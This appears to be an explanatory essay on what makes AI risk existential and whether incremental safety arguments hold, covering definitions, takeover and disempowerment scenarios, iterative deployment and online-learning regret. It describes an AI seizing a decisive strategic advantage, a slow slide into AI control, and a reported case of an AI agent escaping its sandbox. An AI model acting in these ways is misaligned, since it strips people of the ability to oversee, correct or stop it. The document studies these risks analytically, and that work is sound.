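# Existential and Non-Existential AI Risk: Which Safety Arguments Carry Over

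## What makes a risk existential

The harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do ranges from wrongly rejecting a loan application to, in the most pessimistic forecasts, ending humanity. Researchers usually sort these harms by whether the world could recover from them. An existential catastrophe kills all humans or permanently destroys most of humanity's future prospects, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity as a whole could still recover. Ordinary harm is limited in extent and leaves society able to notice it and correct the cause.

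Distinguishing existential from non-existential risks matters because developers mostly make AI safer by correcting failures. They release a system, see what goes wrong, fix it and apply the lesson to the next one, much as aircraft makers have done after crashes. Whether this approach helps against a danger that would leave nobody to make the fix depends on what exactly makes a risk existential. Neither of the usual answers, size and irreversibility, is quite right.

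### Training, testing and deployment

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input, such as a question or a camera image, into an output. A computer sets the parameters during training. It runs the model on an enormous number of examples, measures how far each output is from a target, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The language models behind chatbots first learn to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing. Developers then train them further on answers graded by people or other models and on tasks whose results a program can check. They test the model on problems outside the training examples and deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Deployment means releasing the model to users or installing it in a product. After deployment, the developers can still monitor the model, add filters, retrain it or withdraw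 it.

Problems arise at every stage of developing and using an AI system. Sometimes the training target is a poor stand-in for what people wanted, or the tests miss a fault. A common cause of trouble after release is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which it later operates.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and that its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber suspended its road tests and revised the software before resuming them.

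A program that American hospitals used to pick out patients for extra care failed even in familiar conditions. Its makers had built it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had been spending less on Black patients who were equally ill. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a different target, and this removed most of the bias.

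*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes autonomous car crashes and algorithmic bias as individual or local risks. It notes that the AI Incident Database, a public register, lists over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. In Tempe and in the hospitals, people who were not themselves harmed noticed the harm, worked out its cause and had the power to change the system.

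### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He derived the definition from a grid that sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out that the word "terminal" can mislead, since Bostrom's usage includes some events that people would survive.

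In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) extended the scale of a risk's scope to include future generations and named four classes of existential risk. In the first, humanity goes extinct early. In the second, it survives but stagnates forever, for instance because it never recovers from a collapse. In the third, it reaches technological maturity, but in a hopelessly flawed form. In the fourth, it reaches technological maturity in good shape but then ruins its prospects.

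In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks more briefly than Bostrom does, as risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia.

These are definitions of risk, which depends on what people know. Bostrom counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because there was concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but the people deciding whether to set off the bomb had to act on what they knew.

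Global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition", according to the review *Extinction of the human species*. Grey and Segerie define them as risks that would affect at least roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave recovery possible. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets a lower threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. Separating the two, as Grey and Segerie do, has the advantage of making the question of recovery explicit.

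### Who is left to learn

Discussions of extreme risk often conflate how many people an event harms, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether anyone survives to learn from it.

Derek Parfit's thought experiment, which Bostrom quotes at length, is the best known about the number of deaths. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit saw it between the two wars, because the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years and that whole future depends on the last 1%. The difference between the two wars also matters for a reason unrelated to the length of the future. One percent of today's population is about 80 million people, and some of them would know what had happened and why. Perhaps they could not rebuild, but they would have a chance to avoid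 doing it again, which nobody would have after a war that killed everyone.

For any argument that relies on correcting mistakes, the dividing line is whether anyone survives to learn from the harm, as nobody would after an existential catastrophe. Irreversibility is not enough to make a risk existential, because people can learn from harms that are final for the victims. Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe falls in the terminal column of Bostrom's grid, along with genocide and extinction, yet investigators reconstructed the crash within months and engineers changed the car. Genocide destroys a people for good, but after the Second World War the surviving states wrote a convention against it, though they have kept it poorly since.

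Bostrom argued in 2002 that human attitudes to danger grew out of repeated experience with poisonous foods, epidemics, car accidents and wars. He concluded that waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage cannot work when a disaster would leave no one to respond. Ord calls for "foresight rather than trial and error".

Survival here has to mean more than people staying alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. Under disempowerment, humans may be alive and even prosperous, but they have lost meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and every realistic way to regain it. They might understand exactly which mistake led them there but be unable to act on that knowledge. To learn from a mistake in the relevant sense, a society must be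 able to notice it, trace its cause and change course.

Surviving a disaster makes it possible for a society to correct its mistakes but doesn't guarantee that it will, even if it has all those abilities. Ord told Axios in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) that trial and error works only while people "feel the sting of the last error", which lasts a few elections or, at best, some generations. After that, the political will to pay for defences fades.

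Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential catastrophe do not exactly separate catastrophes that humanity could learn from and those it could not. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), a survey of rival definitions, gives the example of climate change so extreme that it permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support. This would count as an existential catastrophe because much of humanity's potential would be lost. Yet the smaller civilisation might keep its science and its governments, and learn a great deal from what it had done. Such cases are rare in the AI literature, where most of the feared outcomes eliminate people or take away their power to act.

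### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

People usually picture an AI catastrophe as abrupt. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be a single decisive event rather than a series of events that are bad in total. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it does not recover.

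Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is the usual illustration of a decisive catastrophe. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, has the single goal of making paperclips. This is a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The system acquires more computing power because that helps with almost any goal, including making paperclips. The added power makes it better at acquiring factories and energy and at getting around people who object. At some point it has what theorists call a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to disempower humanity if it tried. In Kasirzadeh's analysis, the disruption has one source and reaches nearly every part of the economy, and nothing counteracts it.

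Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Attackers use poorly secured household devices to attack infrastructure. Surveillance has spread through both democracies and dictatorships, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival blocs run separate financial systems. None of this is existential, but then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news riot, governments busy with domestic problems cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

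Kasirzadeh therefore concludes that a strict separation between social and existential risks from AI is "epistemically unsound", and proposes combining central control of the most advanced systems with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share signs of accumulating strain. The conclusion holds better for causes than for outcomes. After a disaster, one can still ask whether humanity recovered. But nobody can permanently classify a single harm, such as a data breach, as non-existential, because its consequences depend on how much strain the surrounding institutions are already under.

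It is still unclear how likely such a collapse is, and the last step of the 2040 scenario is its weakest. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That is good evidence that crises spread, but much weaker evidence that the survivors would never rebuild. Bostrom had already insisted that any plausible story of permanent collapse must explain why recovery fails. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise ask for a separate argument at every step between a first failure and a permanent outcome. Kasirzadeh leaves to later work the thresholds at which strain becomes critical and the simulations that might support the hypothesis.

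Bostrom's 2002 list already included slow catastrophes. He called them "whimpers", in which a civilisation drifts gradually and irrevocably away from everything people value, possibly because of choices made long before anyone sees the result. Kasirzadeh adds a route to slow catastrophe through the harms AI already causes. Several of these harms, especially propaganda and the loss of trusted sources, damage a society's ability to find out that something is wrong. Correction remains possible throughout such a decline but gets harder at each stage.

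### Four hard cases

Under both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, neither a billion-dollar cyberattack nor a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity would normally count as an existential catastrophe. A permanent dictatorship and a slow loss of human control are harder to classify, and the definitions leave room for disagreement about both.

A billion dollars is less than a thousandth of one percent of the world's annual output. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which spread from Ukrainian accounting software to shipping and drug companies worldwide, caused about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate, and the companies rebuilt their networks. An AI-assisted attack that did about a billion dollars in damage would be ordinary harm by Chin's standard too, though some laws set their thresholds for catastrophic risk far lower.

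But suppose the attack hits Kasirzadeh's brittle world of 2040 and causes its collapse. Is the attack then the existential catastrophe? Greaves considers a definition that covers any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Read literally, it could cover helping a stranger across the road, if that changed who was later born and so led, a century on, to a permanent tyranny. Greaves finds this result a little strange and perhaps harmless, since nobody could have foreseen the connection or would have had reason to prevent the act. With the cyberattack, it seems more sensible to treat the years of erosion and the attack itself as one process, and to look for the risk in the erosion.

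A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people today. In *To understand pandemics, it is important to consider history’s worst-case scenarios*, Ord estimates that the Black Death killed between 5% and 14% of all people alive, and between a quarter and half of all Europeans, within six years. Civilisation in the stricken regions faltered and then recovered, and Ord infers that humanity would probably come through similar death rates even if they were worldwide. This inference is debatable because modern cities, unlike medieval villages, don't grow most of their own food, though modern societies also know what causes disease. Greaves lists among existential catastrophes a pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. That pandemic is existential because civilisation fails to recover, and a death toll of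 one in ten gives little reason to expect such a failure.

Whether a dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how long it lasts. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be horrible, but humanity as a whole could endure it. A world government that used advanced surveillance to prevent revolt might permanently close off humanity's potential, and so might a small group that controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. Ord calls such an outcome an "unrecoverable dystopia". Greaves observes that nobody present at the takeover could know whether it was permanent. If the definition depends on what actually happens, people would have to wait, possibly for centuries, to learn whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe.

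Greaves explores an alternative definition based on expected value, which is roughly the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose a new regime has a 90% chance of lasting forever and would, if it lasted, destroy nearly all the value of the future. Its seizure of power cuts expected value by about nine tenths, so it is an existential catastrophe on the first day, even if rebels overthrow the regime twenty years later. Under the definition based on actual results, those twenty years were a terrible episode from which humanity recovered. Both verdicts are defensible, but people deciding whether to prevent the takeover need the forward-looking one.

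A permanent regime might also be only moderately bad. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue against treating likely futures as either extremely good or close to worthless. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, they write that values, institutions and the distribution of power could all become fixed in the coming century, and that people could influence what becomes fixed. On their view, a regime that permanently removed a third of humanity's prospects would matter enormously without being existential. A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* replied that most such lock-ins would leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise possible, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. The commenter and MacAskill and Assadi disagree about how good the locked-in futures would be, which no definition of existential risk can settle.

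The slow loss of control is the most disputed case of the four. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's description of it as a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in which an ever larger share of power passes to AI systems. Governments and companies might hand over budgets, then policing, then the drafting of laws, while keeping the formal right to take back each of these at any time. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that such delegation becomes existential only when the loss of human agency is permanent and no realistic means of restoring it remains. That test is reasonable, but people living through the slide could disagree in good faith about whether it had been met.

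They could also disagree about whether it was a catastrophe at all. Even if the systems governed well and everyone lived comfortably, Sienicki and Sienicki would count this as permanent disempowerment. Bostrom's definition concerns the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth, which need not be human. Greaves allows that an AI takeover in which humanity died out might not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create great numbers of flourishing beings. Philosophers will not settle soon whose future counts, but people who cannot replace the systems that govern them have no way to repair a fault in those systems, however well things have gone so far.

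## The arguments for making AI safe in small steps

AI companies mostly hope to avoid irreparable failures by releasing systems gradually and learning from each release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls this iterative deployment. It relies on an incremental safety argument, which holds that developers can keep AI safe by taking small steps and using experience from earlier steps to correct later ones.

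People who favor making AI safe in small steps often make several arguments at once. They may argue that developers fix faults as they find them, that the next system will be much like the last, that earlier warnings about AI did not come true, or that a new system adds little to existing dangers. These arguments have different premises, so one can fail while the others hold.

### Correcting faults

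The correction argument has three premises: faults in an AI system show up in testing or use, the developer can then trace and remove them, and until they are removed, the harm stays small enough that people can still do this work. If all three hold, a system gets safer the longer people use it, and its successors start with the repairs already made.

A strong advantage of making AI safe in small steps is that it requires little foresight. The makers of the hospital program that underrated Black patients' needs did not anticipate the fault, and researchers found it in real patients' records. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it does not expect theory alone to predict every future problem. In a 2023 statement, it said that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far.

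Users also discover abilities that a company's own testers miss, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most mental work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harms after release, since even perfectly designed policies will not prevent every bad outcome.

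Existential risk casts doubt on the third premise. Shah and colleagues concede that severe risks need a radically different approach than most other risks do, because developers "cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild". Bommasani and colleagues warn of potentially irreversible harms and want lawmakers to use modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as evidence of past harm.

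Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that it makes failures happen earlier, when people can survive them. In 2023, OpenAI gave this reason for releasing less powerful versions first, saying it wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. The reply works if the dangerous faults of strong systems also appear in weak ones. OpenAI claims only that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Proofs in learning theory that a learner's mistakes become rare generally assume that the learner can recover from any single mistake.

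OpenAI also expects that some future models may be too risky for general release. It might test these in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or release tools the AI developed instead of the AI itself. These precautions are sensible, but they would leave fewer people looking for faults in the systems developers understand least.

### Taking small steps

The small-steps argument starts from a system that has proved safe in use. The next system differs from it only a little, and a little more capability brings at most a little more danger. So it should be nearly as safe, and developers can prepare for the difference. Once it has also proved safe in use, the same reasoning applies to its successor.

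In a 2025 statement, OpenAI said it had once pictured AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to practise for the moment was to treat existing systems with far more caution than their power seemed to call for. OpenAI says it took this approach when it initially withheld GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. It now expects the first AGI to be one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems. On this newer view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment helps safety. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have criticised the statement.

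Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They think that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. Under approximate continuity, developers need to prepare only for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several rounds of scaling. They can tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model that suddenly excels at one task will probably still lack other skills that a real-world project needs.

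They make four claims in support of the assumption:

1. Large jumps are rare in any technology that many people are working hard to improve. The work splits into many smaller problems, so a breakthrough on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. A historical search by Katja Grace and colleagues found several jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress, but Grace still put the base rate for AI fairly low.
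2. Ordinary scaling of AI has tended not to produce sudden large jumps on broad tests of ability.
3. Narrow skills sometimes improve unpredictably, but this is fairly uncommon, and performance almost never goes from chance level to above 90% in one round of scaling.
4. The specific mechanisms that people have proposed for a future jump do not seem likely.

The assumption is explicitly about progress relative to inputs such as research effort, not calendar time. Shah and colleagues think AI may come to automate AI research. Progress could then be abrupt in calendar time but smooth relative to the inputs, because research effort would also have increased sharply.

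They illustrate this with a model from growth economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort. The growth rate of A is proportional to I^λ × A^(−β), where λ reflects how much extra effort helps and β reflects how much harder new ideas get to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. In computer chess, which has the best data, researchers estimated the ratio λ/β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields the median estimate was above 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. The model tends to overestimate growth because it ignores the experiments that research needs, and to underestimate it because it ignores growth in computing power.

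If progress did speed up in this way, people would still read, test and legislate at human speed. Shah and colleagues answer that AI would have to do much of the safety work too. That may be the only workable approach, but it means relying on AI systems to check their successors when humans are least able to check either.

Their four claims are decent evidence about capability. But the small-steps argument also depends on danger growing smoothly with capability, and it may not. If a plan has fifty stages that must all succeed, and success at each is independent of the others, an AI that gets each stage right 90% of the time completes the plan about 0.5% of the time. At 95% per stage it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 60%. Shah and colleagues find it reassuring that the dangers they worry about involve complex plans, which need reliable performance. That is reassuring while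 reliability is low, but once reliability is high, further improvements increase the danger steeply.

The total risk also grows with the number of steps. If a developer takes fifty steps, each with an independent 1% chance of an irrecoverable disaster, the chance of surviving them all is 0.99^50, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of disaster. Keeping the total risk to 1% would require a risk of only about one in 5,000 per step. Ordinary harm doesn't accumulate in the same way, because a company can recover from it. If each step instead carried a 1% chance of a product recall, the company would face an average of 0.5 recalls over the fifty steps, and it could pay for a recall and continue.

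The small-steps argument depends on the correction argument, because making the steps smaller doesn't help unless the developer learns between them. If the developer splits each step in two and so halves its risk, a hundred steps at 0.5% still give a total risk of about 39%. But if each success cut the risk of the next step by a tenth, starting from 1%, the total over fifty steps would be about 9.5%, and further steps would barely raise it.

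The risks at different steps may not be independent. If the 1% reflects doubt about something common to all the steps, such as whether the company's training method works at all, the first step might resolve that doubt, and the total risk could stay close to 1%. But the risk per step might also rise, since more capable systems can do more damage.

### Measuring a step

Nobody can tell whether a step is small without a unit of measurement, and the available units give different answers.

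AI now improves more per year than it used to. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR relied on an index that Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

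The figure is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited about 80% of it to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

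Progress was already fast in the period METR used for comparison. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on Epoch's own index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The two findings cover different sets of models, but together they suggest that progress is now very roughly three times as fast as in 2023.

None of this contradicts approximate continuity, because AI's own research labour counts as an input. That also makes the assumption hard to refute, since anyone who sees a jump can attribute it to an unmeasured input. The speed of progress in calendar time still matters to a company's safety team. If that speed doubles, the company can either keep its old release schedule and take steps twice as large, or keep the steps the same size and have half as long to learn from each.

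A company can also cross one of its own warning thresholds without noticing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

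OpenAI has proposed a different unit, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, measured on internal code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and by the time the loss reached about 0.76, models were beginning to solve open mathematical problems.

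Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested on 22 November 2026 that companies agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He therefore expects a small, predictable change in the measure he proposes to bring large changes in ability that he can't identify in advance.

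On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

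Perplexity is a poor basis for comparing companies. Models read text in fragments called tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring perplexity per character would remove that distortion, but each company would still be testing on its own private code.

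Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, a considerable step that loss does not show. Kaplan also warns that companies held to a limit on loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

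The argument for small steps depends on measuring their size in a way that tracks danger, and neither loss nor a capability index was designed for that. Altman and Brockman come closer when they tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what the models do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a similar measure, of how well the company can oversee and intervene in what its AI agents do, alongside the share of AI research done by AI and the allocation of computing power. By this standard, a step is small if people can still understand and stop the system afterward, even if its scores have risen a lot.

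### Warnings that did not come true

The track-record argument relies on past results, which avoids the problem of measurement. People warned about earlier AI systems, developers released them anyway, and the predicted disasters did not happen. If today's warnings are of the same kind, they also deserve scepticism.

The usual example is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because of concerns about malicious use. No wave of harm followed the full release, and anyone can now download far stronger models. The wider record of AI forecasting is also poor. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts contradicted one another and that their forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts' forecasts.

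But forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful power from nuclear reactions as "moonshine", and days later Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Such mistakes justify wide uncertainty, including the possibility that things will go worse than expected. Some warnings also fail to come true because people act on them.

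A good safety record is strong evidence about ordinary harm. If millions of people use a system for a year and few are hurt, the injury rate is low. Using such a record to dismiss warnings of existential risk assumes that these warnings are like earlier ones, which is doubtful. GPT-2 could not have disempowered humanity, so its harmlessness is little evidence about a system that could. A clean record is also limited evidence because no one would be alive to observe a record that included extinction.

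There have been recent failures on a smaller scale. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. This supports the correction argument, since the company noticed the failure and stopped, at what it called "a real competitive cost". But it weakens the track-record argument, because people had warned that AI might escape containment.

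### Adding little to what exists

A developer may admit that a system is dangerous and still argue that releasing it is acceptable because it only slightly increases the danger that already exists. This is the marginal-risk argument, where marginal risk means the risk a system adds beyond what exists without it.

It is often right to judge an AI model by the risk it adds beyond what already exists. If a chatbot gives instructions for making a poison, and any university library has the same instructions, withholding the chatbot protects hardly anyone. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues urged researchers to assess openly downloadable models by comparing them with existing technology, such as search engines. To make that comparison, critics must specify what a model would let people do that they could not do before.

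However, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule permits any model that raises an amateur's chance of producing a dangerous virus by no more than 5% of its current level. The first model raises the chance by 5%, and the developer of the second measures from this higher level. After twenty such releases, the chance is about 2.7 times its original level, and after fifty it is more than eleven times that level, although every release complied with the rule. If the rule had fixed the baseline at the original level, it would have blocked the second release.

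Companies also raise the baseline for one another. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One condition is that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Such a clause can be reasonable for one company, because its restraint would not take the competitor's model off the market. But if every company adopts one, a single careless release can lower the standard for all of them. Altman and Brockman's call for common limits partly addresses this problem. They argue that cautious companies get left behind without shared rules.

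An existential risk casts doubt on both premises. The existing level of danger may itself be unacceptable. A steady 1% chance of existential catastrophe per year adds up to the same 39% over fifty years, even if no new system makes it worse. Developers also cannot safely assume that a small increase in ability brings only a small increase in danger. The last modest improvement before an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage might raise its benchmark scores by a few points but add most of the danger. Judging each system by the danger it adds is better suited to harms that accumulate, such as cases of fraud.

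### A climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that preventing a small failure can be a loss. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, the climber asks for chalk to get a better grip. The chalk would only make the climber fall from higher up, so it is kinder to refuse.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

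1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, one should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure than without them.
4. One should not do something if one expects it to make things go worse.

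It follows that people should not provide safety measures for AI. Cappelen and colleagues call this a puzzle, because apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and they ask which premise is false. They do not apply the argument to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists in aircraft maintenance, because those measures do not obviously make the instruments or aircraft more dangerous over time.

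Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and institutions, and that near-perfect safety requires fine control, which doing damage does not. Even if AI strengthened protection and danger equally, the balance between them would fluctuate, and one moment when danger outweighed protection would be enough for failure.

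The second reply is that we can limit the damage an AI failure does, as a net would for the climber. They answer that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, and that some of these measures would also delay the failure until AI was more powerful. They make an exception for measures that work like handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab on the way down. Handles could be a great idea even if they let the climber go higher.

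Other critics object to the focus on the first failure, because a serious failure might teach people enough to prevent later ones, or AI's benefits might outweigh even a final disaster. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their reasoning applies again to every later climb, and that weighing such distant benefits against the harms is highly speculative. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a bad enough first failure would end all climbing.

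A further objection concerns what happens after an early failure. In one example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Anyone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. The reply is that nobody can be sure later AI disasters will happen whether or not an early one does, and that an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent worse ones.

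On this reply, the anti-safety argument depends on people learning from failure. Suppose that an early failure without safety measures does 1 unit of harm, while with them there is a 10% chance of a later failure that does 1,000 units. If the early failure leads people to stop or change course, the expected harm is 1 unit without safety measures and 100 units with them. The argument then succeeds even though the later failure is far from certain, and it is stronger if that failure would be existential. But if development continues unchanged after the early failure, leaving out safety measures adds the harm of that failure without preventing the later one.

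The third premise is also much more plausible for some safety measures than for others. Training that stops a model from making small, embarrassing mistakes also makes it easier to sell and to trust with more important work. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI which seems safe will attract more funding and so advance faster. The premise is much less plausible for a limit like the one OpenAI proposed. If companies kept to that limit, AI could not pass an agreed level until their ability to monitor it had reached a set milestone.

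## Why learning from mistakes requires mistakes one can recover from

The plan to correct AI faults as they appear has a mathematical counterpart in online learning, the study of programs that learn while they act. Theorists have proved that some simple programs of this kind do nearly as well, on average, as if they had known the best fixed strategy from the start. Nearly all these proofs assume that no single mistake does too much harm. A few recent papers drop that assumption, and in those papers a learner stays safe only if it has some substitute for trial and error.

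### Regret

*Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) introduces the field with a guessing game. In each round, an opponent secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the opponent reveals it. The player's loss is the square of the difference between the guess and the number. The opponent may pick at random, follow a pattern or try to make the player lose.

Nobody can guess well against an unpredictable opponent, so theorists compare the player with a modest standard, the best single number to have guessed in every round. The player's regret is their total payment minus what they would have paid by always guessing that number. If the opponent alternates between 0 and 1, the best single guess is 0.5, and a player who always guesses it pays 0.25 per round. Any player who pays 0.25 per round therefore has no regret, despite never guessing correctly.

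One good strategy is to guess the average of all the numbers so far. Each new number tends to move this average less and less, and Orabona proves that the regret after T rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln T, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 32 after a thousand rounds, or 0.03 per round, and about 59 after a million, or 0.00006 per round. Theorists call a strategy "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game goes on. The name can mislead, because total regret may keep growing forever. Leonard Savage, the statistician who seems to have introduced the idea in 1951, disliked the word "regret" because it seemed "charged with emotion".

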